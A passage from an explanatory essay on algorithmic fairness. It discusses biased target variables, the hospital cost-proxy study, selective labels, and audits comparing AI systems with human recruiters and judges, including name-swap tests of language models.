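|---|---|---|
| Average true performance | 70 | 70 |
| Average predicted rating | 70 | 65 |
| True performance needed to get the job | 68 | 73 |
| Share whose true performance is at least 68 | 60% | 60% |
| Share hired | 60% | 35% |

A quarter of group B would do the job well enough but don't get it. The system still passes most audits. Auditors who compare its predictions with the ratings find no errors, so it is calibrated and has false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups. It fails only demographic parity, and a manager who trusts the ratings would explain that as a difference in merit. A system that predicted the ratings less accurately might have treated group B better.

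If the firm hid each applicant's group and every proxy for it from the system, the system would average the accurate ratings with the low ones and predict a rating 2.5 points below true performance for everyone. It would rank applicants correctly, but they would need a true performance of 70.5 to meet the cut-off of 68. Information about each pupil's group helped the university's system correct biased references because its target variable, later college grades, was sound. The firm's target variable is biased, so information about each applicant's group helps its system reproduce that bias.

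Adding five points to every prediction for B would fix the problem if the supervisors had caused the whole gap. If the gap were real, the same correction would let in members of B who perform at only 63.

Arrest records raise the same difficulty in criminal justice. Suppose that in each of two groups, 300 of every 1,000 released defendants commit another crime, but the police catch 60 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 per cent in the other. The records will show 180 reoffenders per 1,000 in the first group and 120 in the second, so an accurate model of arrests will rate the first group's average risk 50 per cent higher. Checks for calibration or error-rate balance would normally treat those arrests as the true outcomes. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report on a workshop of computer scientists and economists, calls future arrest a poor and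 potentially biased proxy for crime. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) adds that true reoffending rates are usually impossible to measure, so people have to rely on assumptions about them.

### When cost stood in for illness

Need can be a form of merit when the scarce good is help, as Singh and colleagues note. It can also be as hard to measure as ability. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

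Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software in detail, but these researchers could see the data it used, the scores it gave and the outcome it was built to predict. They had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. The claims data included diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

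Among patients at the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

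The software's developers had used cost as a proxy for illness, but the relationship between cost and illness differs by race. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to see a doctor, even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. Black patients may also trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

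To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This much-quoted figure assumes that the hospital knows exactly how many chronic conditions each patient has that year, which no forecast could tell it. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target variable, and the results are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve:

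| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model was better at identifying sick patients but worse at identifying expensive ones. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might reasonably prefer one of the cost models, but it should then admit that it is not choosing the patients with the greatest need.

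Doctors made the final decision on enrolling many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9 per cent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

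The number of recorded chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because a patient usually has to see a doctor before a condition enters the record. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94, so the count may still understate their illness, though it is closer to what the programmes were for.

The study changed what reviewers look for. The first question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, and the paper uses this case as an illustration. Routine checking has developed more slowly, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for it. Obermeyer and colleagues list other suspect targets, including supervisors' ratings in hiring, recorded crime in policing,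 and death rates, which penalise hospitals that serve poor patients when used to measure hospital quality.

### When patients' pain replaced the expert's grade

In 2021 Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer, questioned an expert standard by changing the prediction target. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or radiologists may miss damage inside the knee. Which explanation is right affects treatment, because knee replacement surgery can treat damage inside the knee but not stress.

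Radiologists usually grade arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. A conventional project would train a model to reproduce those grades, so the model would also miss anything the grades miss. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported on a scale of 0 to 100. They trained it on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295.

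In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees that radiologists had given the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 per cent of it. Among knees that the network had given the same severity score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43 per cent, nearly five times as much as the grade. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did.

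The network also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within racial groups. It could not have done this just by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

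If surgeons considered operating only on knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees would qualify under the radiologists' grade and 22 per cent under the network's score. Pierson and colleagues called this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the extra operations would help. New patients could not raise their scores by exaggerating their pain, because the network uses only the X-ray.

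*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes the study as a new kind of project, in which researchers build a system specifically to remedy a disparity. *Assessing Pain Research* (2022) describes the result as welcome but uncommon, because machine learning more often risks preserving or widening disparities.

Later work on the same collection of X-rays gives some reason for caution. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, researchers trained models that could "predict" from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The models relied on irrelevant clues, such as differences between X-ray machines and clinics, and when the researchers removed one clue, the models used another. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, describes a model that appeared to detect hip fractures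 but performed far worse once researchers balanced the data for patient characteristics and hospital procedures.

These results don't show that Pierson's network relied on such clues. Her team checked for effects of the clinic and of marks on the images and found none. The network's scores also predicted who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among patients who began with the same pain. But nobody knows which features of the knee the network used. Its scores explained only 16 per cent of the overall variation in pain, against 10 per cent for the radiologists' grade, and predicting pain better doesn't mean the network is better at diagnosing knees. A trial of treatment guided by the scores would show whether the better predictions help patients.

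### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Every patient in the hospital study had a medical record, whether or not they entered the programme, but lenders, employers and courts usually learn outcomes only for the people they accept or release. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the recorded value of the target variable.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 600, and 540 of those borrowers repay. The bank's records don't show how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the bank had approved everyone, the repayment rate could have been anywhere from 54 per cent, if none of those 400 repaid, to 94 per cent, if all of them did.

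Developers often assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as accepted ones with similar files. This assumption fails if the person deciding saw something that isn't in the file, as the prejudiced manager did at interview. It also can't help with kinds of people the firm has never accepted. A firm that has never hired anyone with a long career gap, for example, has no outcomes for people like Ruth.

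A bank can test a stricter lending rule on its old records, because it knows whether the extra people it would now refuse repaid their loans. It can't test a more generous rule this way, because it has no repayment records for people it refused. Researchers who studied bail in New York partly got around this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose similar defendants are randomly assigned to a lenient judge, who releases 90 in every 100, and a strict judge, who releases 70. The researchers can have a model pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to detain, then compare the crimes committed by the remaining 70 with those committed by the 70 the strict judge released. All of these outcomes are on record. But the method can't show what the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have done if released.

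An organisation can also accept some people it would normally reject. The CCC report mentions a proposal for lenders to approve everyone with a high enough score and a random selection of those below it. If the bank approved 40 of its 400 rejected applicants at random and 28 repaid, it could estimate that about 70 per cent of all 400 would have repaid. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent, which would put the repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants between about 76 and 88 per cent. Twelve of the 40 loans would not be repaid, but the range would be much narrower than the 54 to 94 per cent the bank would have without them.

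Randomisation has greater drawbacks in other fields. According to the report, people may find it repugnant in some settings, and few courts would release defendants by lot if judges thought them dangerous. A firm might instead find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere, as researchers did with the medical students whom Yale turned down. This method misses people whom every employer rejected, and someone may do well in one workplace and badly in another. All these methods can show how people similar to a rejected person do on average, but not how that person would have done.

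Random hiring also doesn't correct a biased measure of performance. If the insurance firm hired five applicants with career gaps by lot, it would still be relying on its supervisors' ratings to judge them. Supervisors who distrust such people might mark them down, and the low ratings would seem to justify the firm's old policy. The firm would learn more if someone checked a sample of each new employee's claims without knowing who had handled them.

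## Do AI systems decide more fairly than people?

Better records and a better target variable reduce a system's mistakes but don't eliminate them. The recruiters and judges it might replace make mistakes too, so anyone choosing between the system and people needs to know which makes fewer mistakes and whose mistakes fall more evenly across groups. To find out, researchers need people and machines to judge the same cases, some independent sign of who was right, and a stated standard of fairness, but few studies have all three.

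Many comparisons from before 2025 took decisions that people had already made and simulated what an algorithm would have done instead. In the New York bail research, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. ("Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.)

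The tools that courts use are cruder than that model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compared the PSA's advice on cash bail with judges' decisions. The tool was wrong more often than the judges and flagged more people who would not have reoffended. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing all their decisions would do so depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one.

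*Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tested several screening algorithms on a large firm's past job applications. One algorithm gave extra credit to applicants the firm knew little about, because the firm would learn most from interviewing them. Its picks were more diverse than the recruiters' and more likely to be hired. Conventional algorithms also improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study measured success by whether the firm would make an offer, so it can't show that the algorithms' picks would have done the job better.

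### Interviews by machine

Newer studies test AI on real applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment at a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two, and the main results come from the 53,660 assigned directly to one kind of interviewer. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

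In the 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper, 9.73 per cent of applicants interviewed by an AI got a job offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a human. That is a 12 per cent increase, but only about ten more offers per thousand applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later, and the 2026 version found no decline in the productivity of those hired. So recruiters don't seem to have made the extra offers by lowering their standards.

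The result matters for fairness mainly because the AI reduced noise, meaning differences in treatment that come from luck. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. An applicant who gets a hurried recruiter has less chance to show what she can do than an equally good applicant who gets a patient one. But the AI also added some noise of its own, since 7 per cent of its interviews had technical problems and another 5 per cent ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine.

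However, recruiters who reviewed a human interview had always conducted it themselves, whereas after an AI interview they judged someone they had never spoken to. Some of the extra offers may therefore have come from this lack of contact rather than from how the AI interviewed. A third group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have separated the two explanations.

In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian draws attention to another result, that reports of gender discrimination were half as common after AI interviews as after human ones. The rates were 3.30 per cent of survey respondents in the AI group (62 people) and 5.98 per cent in the human group (22 people). (The 2025 version gives the numbers of respondents as 1,818 and 346, but its percentages work only if those are the people who reported *no* discrimination, which would make the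 totals 1,880 and 368.) At the AI group's rate, about 12 people in the human group would have reported discrimination instead of 22, so the result depends on the responses of about ten people.

It also rests on what applicants felt. Some may not suspect a machine of prejudice however it treats them, and a feeling of discrimination is not a count of the offers that men and women received. Asked how fair the interview was overall, the two groups gave similar answers. Applicants did seem comfortable with the machine: 78 per cent of those given a choice picked it, perhaps partly because it could interview them straight away. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, which the paper discloses.)

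### Scoring the same answers

People still did the judging in that experiment. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared AI judgements with human ones. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and asked most of the 3,296 applicants to record answers to five set questions. A widely used commercial AI tool and a team of four professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria.

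The AI scored women and members of underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher than the recruiters did. The difference shows most clearly in who would have made a shortlist:

| | Men | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI's top quarter | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| AI's top tenth | 42.2% | 42.0% |

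These figures do not show that the AI was fairer. If fairness means equal average scores for men and women, the recruiters came closer to it. They scored men about 0.11 standard deviations above women, a difference that could be due to chance, while the AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men. Anyone who claims the AI was fairer has to argue that its scores were more accurate and that women really did give better answers.

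To check accuracy, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80 per cent of them. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the difference was 6.8 points for the AI's scores and 0.9 for the recruiters'. The AI's scores predicted this outcome equally well for men and women and for different ethnic groups.

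This is better evidence than most studies have, but neither the AI nor the recruiters were good at predicting who would find a new job. The AI's scores explained about 2 per cent of the variation in that outcome, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6 per cent. Finding a job also depends on what other employers think. The company behind the tool served more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 at the time, so other employers may have assessed some applicants with the same software. Its scores would then have helped cause the outcome they predicted.

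The recruiters made recognisable kinds of mistakes. They tended to score later answers much the same as the first, with correlations above 0.8, whereas the AI's scores for different answers correlated at only about 0.5. The recruiters' scores also drifted and became less predictive over the working day. There were only four recruiters, so it is hard to know how typical this is.

The gap between men and women may have a simpler cause, which is that the AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to recordings and so knew far more about how each applicant looked and sounded. If that lowered women's scores, an employer could get much of the benefit by giving its recruiters transcripts. The AI had learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, which fits the older finding that a model of an expert can outperform the expert.

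Many applicants dropped out when asked to record their interview answers, and no scoring method could correct for that. When applicants only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85 per cent did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68 per cent took part, but only 40 per cent of those asked to record their answers finished. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish recording. It made little difference whether the invitation promised a human or an AI assessor, so the one-way recording seems to have put people off. An employer who counted only the women on the AI's shortlist would overlook those who dropped out before being assessed.

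### Names on applications

Language models are far easier to test for bias than employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the test that Kline and colleagues ran on large US companies and gave it to fourteen models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level job adverts. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

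The five models whose release months the paper discusses show how the gap changed:

| Model | Released | Gap in callbacks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | November 2024 | No reliable gap |
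| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | No reliable gap |

Of the other nine models, all released in 2024 or later, seven favoured Black names: GLM-5.1 by 1.60 points, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 by 1.04 each, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.70, Gemma 4 by 0.67, Grok 4.1 Fast by 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.37. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b had no reliable gap between Black and white names.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve other models tested, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, with the largest gap in Claude 3 Haiku. The other two had no reliable gap.

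By comparison, Kline and colleagues found a 2.1-point advantage for white names among employers. (Gao and colleagues use 1.6 points, a figure adjusted for employer and occupation.) GPT-3.5-turbo was therefore about as biased as the average large employer, and nearly all the later models had smaller racial gaps than either. The comparison is rough because employers received full applications and had 30 days to reply, while the models saw only a bare profile and the advert's firm, job title, location and date.

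An average gap also doesn't show how often a name changed the answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A model with no average gap could still be deciding many cases by name. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. Its 3.01-point gap implies that about 2,180 of those favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Nobody should lose an interview because of a name, so all 3,643 differences were faults, but the gap reflects only the 720 or so that don't cancel out. Even Gemma 4, the steadiest of the later models, changed its answer in 547 pairs.

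Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial learning from text first reversed the gap and then began to remove it. That is plausible, but their evidence for 2023 comes from one model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and several other models from the same period on 120 CVs and found that they were, on average, about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than an identical man. Different CVs and a differently worded question seem to be enough to change the direction of the gap.

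Most of the same models proposed lower salaries for women when asked what to offer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. Every model estimated a higher salary for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent on average. Part of this gap came from wording the researchers deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. An employer who checked only callbacks could conclude that a model favoured women and then use its lower salary estimates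 to underpay them.

The wording of the job advert can also matter. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates who differed only in their stated sex or race. Adverts full of words like "competitive" lowered the scores of women, and phrases like "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. The models are small enough to run on a home computer and the profiles stated race outright, so larger models reading ordinary CVs may behave differently. Still, a firm that tests its system on one advert learns little about how the system will score candidates for a different one.

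### Is a reversed gap an improvement?

A shift from favouring white names by two points to favouring Black names by half a point is an improvement in one sense, because the name now makes less difference on average. The reversal is less welcome, and Gao and colleagues reject it because they think a hiring tool should not favour either group.

If other employers still disfavour Black applicants, a model that favours them could offset that bias on average, but it would also turn away white applicants because of their names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 pairs of equally qualified Black and white candidates apply to each of two firms. At one firm, prejudiced managers reject 20 Black candidates they would have hired with white names. At the other, a model rejects 20 white candidates because of their names. The average gap across the two firms is zero, but 40 people have lost a job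 because of their names, and the 20 white candidates were not responsible for the rejections at the first firm.

The defence is stronger when both biases affect the same people. Even Mulligan allows a firm to raise Black candidates' scores to offset its own interviewers' bias. But such a correction has to match a measured bias. The models in the audit scored the same profiles, yet their gaps range from 2.12 points in one direction to 3.01 in the other, and two Meta models released four months apart differ by almost three points. Most of these gaps therefore can't be the right correction for any particular firm.

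A small gap in a simple test also doesn't guarantee a small gap under realistic conditions. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. If the insurance firm's system had such a gap, Ruth might get an interview that its managers would have refused her, but she would get it because she is a woman, and a man who had left work to look after his father would not get one.

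### Judges, models and sympathy

Courts raise a harder case than names on CVs, because a judge may be influenced by a fact that some people think *should* matter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested a language model with an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with law students. The participants heard an appeal by an officer convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

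Spamann and Klöhn varied two things. Some participants received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and others one that supported overturning it. Some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Nothing in the legal question turned on the defendant's character. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four combinations. The contrast is sharpest where the earlier decision supported the conviction:

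| Share upholding the conviction | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |

The judges' decisions depended heavily on what kind of man the defendant was. Yet none of their written reasons mentioned sympathy, so someone who read only the reasons would have thought the judges were applying the law. In three cases, a judge's reasons supported the opposite result from the one the judge chose. The model never made this mistake, though each judge had only an hour for the task.

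Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, which is a little generous. When the earlier decision supported overturning the conviction, the model upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often, but still did so about three-quarters of the time. The students upheld it in about 60 per cent of cases. The earlier decision was not binding, so this isn't plainly an error, but the model seems to have favoured the lower court's ruling, as Posner and Saran themselves suspect. The comparison is also weakened because the model worked from summaries of the longest documents, and because 25 runs of one program are not equivalent to 25 judges with different backgrounds. GPT-4o is now an old model, though tests of many others produced largely similar results.

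Whether ignoring sympathy is a strength depends on what judges are for. *Formalism* is the view that judges should decide by legal materials alone, while *legal realists* hold that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from the rules when the result would be wrong. On the realist view, the judges may have seen something in the remorseful defendant that the rules left out, and the model's consistent rulings failed to account for it. Posner and Saran leave the matter open, and note that the model behaved most like the students, whom few people would want as judges.

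For this decision, the model's behaviour looks like fairness. A man's conduct after a war has little bearing on whether a crime requires "specific direction", and if the law does not cover what he did, being unpleasant should not convict him. Posner and Saran allow that remorse might be weak evidence of what he intended. But a judge who is swayed by good character on a point of law is harder on defendants who can't show it. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so some of what looks like mercy may have been a reaction to nationality.

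Sentencing is different because many people think remorse should count. A sentencing system would have to take remorse into account, and GPT-4o did this poorly. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them, and it stopped responding to the precedent. A legislature that wanted mercy would not have got it by adding a sentence to the instructions.

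Other irrelevant facts do influence language models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on short stories adapted from experiments with people. Some stories measured the *halo effect*, in which one impressive feature affects unrelated judgements, and others measured the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been a victim.

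| What changed in the story | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Her moral rating rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The company sued for discrimination is prestigious | Damages are 3 times higher | 1.6 to 3.1 times higher |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to about a year longer |
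| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises 1.5 points out of 10 | Rises 0.1 to 0.6 points |

A famous university influenced the models' judgments less than it influences people's, and the models judged victims more favorably than people do. Unlike people in the original research, the models did not judge a victim of sexual assault less favorably for having at first agreed to intimacy. But the human figures come from separate experiments with different wording, and each model's figure averages only ten answers, some from models that often refused, so the table is better evidence that such effects exist than of how models compare with people.

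A language model can also give the same case different answers on different runs, because it normally picks its words partly at random. The averages hide this variation, which Franglen's program never had. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ratings of how likely a death sentence was ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. A court could reduce this noise by running a case many times and averaging the results, which it can't do with a judge, but if a defendant's case is run only once, the outcome depends partly on chance.

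### When people can overrule the machine

Most of the systems that courts use are oracles, so the fairness of the result depends on the judge as well as the advice, and good advice can make no difference. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges decided 1,891 cases with or without the PSA's recommendation. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it, for men, women or any racial group.

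Earlier research seemed more encouraging. A review of 22 studies found that courts using risk tools jailed somewhat fewer people and saw slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges defer blindly to the software. One tool in Virginia became less influential over time.

When judges can overrule a tool, their decisions can bring back the unfairness it was meant to remove. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same risk, and judges overrule it for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants. More Black defendants are detained despite equal recommendations, and a test of the software alone would miss the disparity. The economist Alex Albright found this kind of pattern in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation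 of release without cash bail for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges' departures from its advice were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders, while departures linked to age, marriage or employment were associated with leniency. The pattern is consistent with prejudice but doesn't prove it, because judges may have known things about these people that the tool did not.

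People outside the courts may be much more willing to follow advice, including bad advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, even when the system was moderately biased. Judges may trust their own experience more, or people in an experiment may have little reason to disagree with the system. Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee that anyone will catch the system's bias.

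Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could overrule a software tool's bail recommendations and found that a minority made better decisions than the tool. These judges were tougher on defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances, details that the researchers had to collect from the case reports. The judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. Both groups used information the software lacked, and a court could tell them apart only by recording every override and its outcome.

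## Does judging by merit carry past injustice forward?

One objection to judging by merit applies even to decision systems that make no mistakes. If past injustice has left one group with less money or fewer skills, an accurate system will rate members of that group as less creditworthy or less qualified and give them less, so the past injustice causes them further loss. This differs from a court jailing someone for having an out-of-state address, which is probably a mistake that better evidence could correct.

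Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups ask a bank for the same kind of home loan. In group A, 800 would repay, but in group B only 600 would, because employers have discriminated against its members for years and left them with lower pay and smaller savings. The bank's system predicts every case correctly, and the bank lends to the 1,400 people who would repay. Darnell, a hypothetical borrower from Deborah Hellman's work, is one of the 400 people it refuses in group B. Employers have passed him over because his name sounds Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. In this version, the bank is right that he would default.

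An audit of this bank would find no false positives or false negatives in either group, and everyone it lends to repays. The bank fails only demographic parity, because it approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, use this contrast to sort fairness measures. They call a measure, such as error-rate balance, *bias-preserving* if a system that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly will always satisfy it. If even a perfect system can fail the measure, as with demographic parity, they call it *bias-transforming*. A bank that adopts a bias-transforming measure may therefore have to change who gets loans.

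The labels are useful but can mislead. A bias-preserving measure can carry forward both inaccurate records and accurate records of unfair conditions. A bias-transforming measure may change nothing, depending on whom it compares. Wachter and her colleagues favour comparing groups among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. If the bank compares only applicants with the same income, much of the gap between A and B may disappear, because the discrimination harmed one group by lowering its members' incomes.

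### Fair by the lender's own aim

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explain why this bank would pass so many tests. The usual measures define merit as whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, which for a bank is repayment. Kasy and Abebe concentrate on *predictive parity*, which requires approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group. A bank that predicts repayment perfectly and lends to everyone who will repay automatically meets this standard, regardless of why fewer people in group B can repay. A bank can fail only if it acts against its own aim, measures repayment badly or predicts it imperfectly.

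In one of their examples, fairness of this kind improves while inequality gets worse. Applied to the bank, the example starts with the bank knowing only which group each applicant belongs to. The bank makes money if more than half its borrowers repay, so it lends to all 2,000 people. This is unfair by predictive parity, since 80 per cent of borrowers repay in group A and 60 per cent in group B. The bank then acquires its perfect system and lends only to the 1,400 people who will repay. Its lending is now perfectly fair by that measure, but 600 people have lost their loans, 400 of them from group B.

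A second example adds advantages that people have before the decision. Members of A start with one unit of well-being, members of B start with none, and a job adds one. While the government pays a firm to hire from B, the firm hires everyone except the unproductive members of A. Productive members of A end up with 2 units and everyone else with 1. When the payments stop, the firm hires only productive people, and the unproductive members of B fall to 0. By predictive parity, the change is an improvement, because the firm's recruits from both groups are now all productive.

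Kasy and Abebe also estimated how different COMPAS scores would have changed the time defendants spent in jail. A score above 4 out of 10 counts as high:

| Scenario | High scorers who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one point lower for Black defendants and one higher for white | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
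| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

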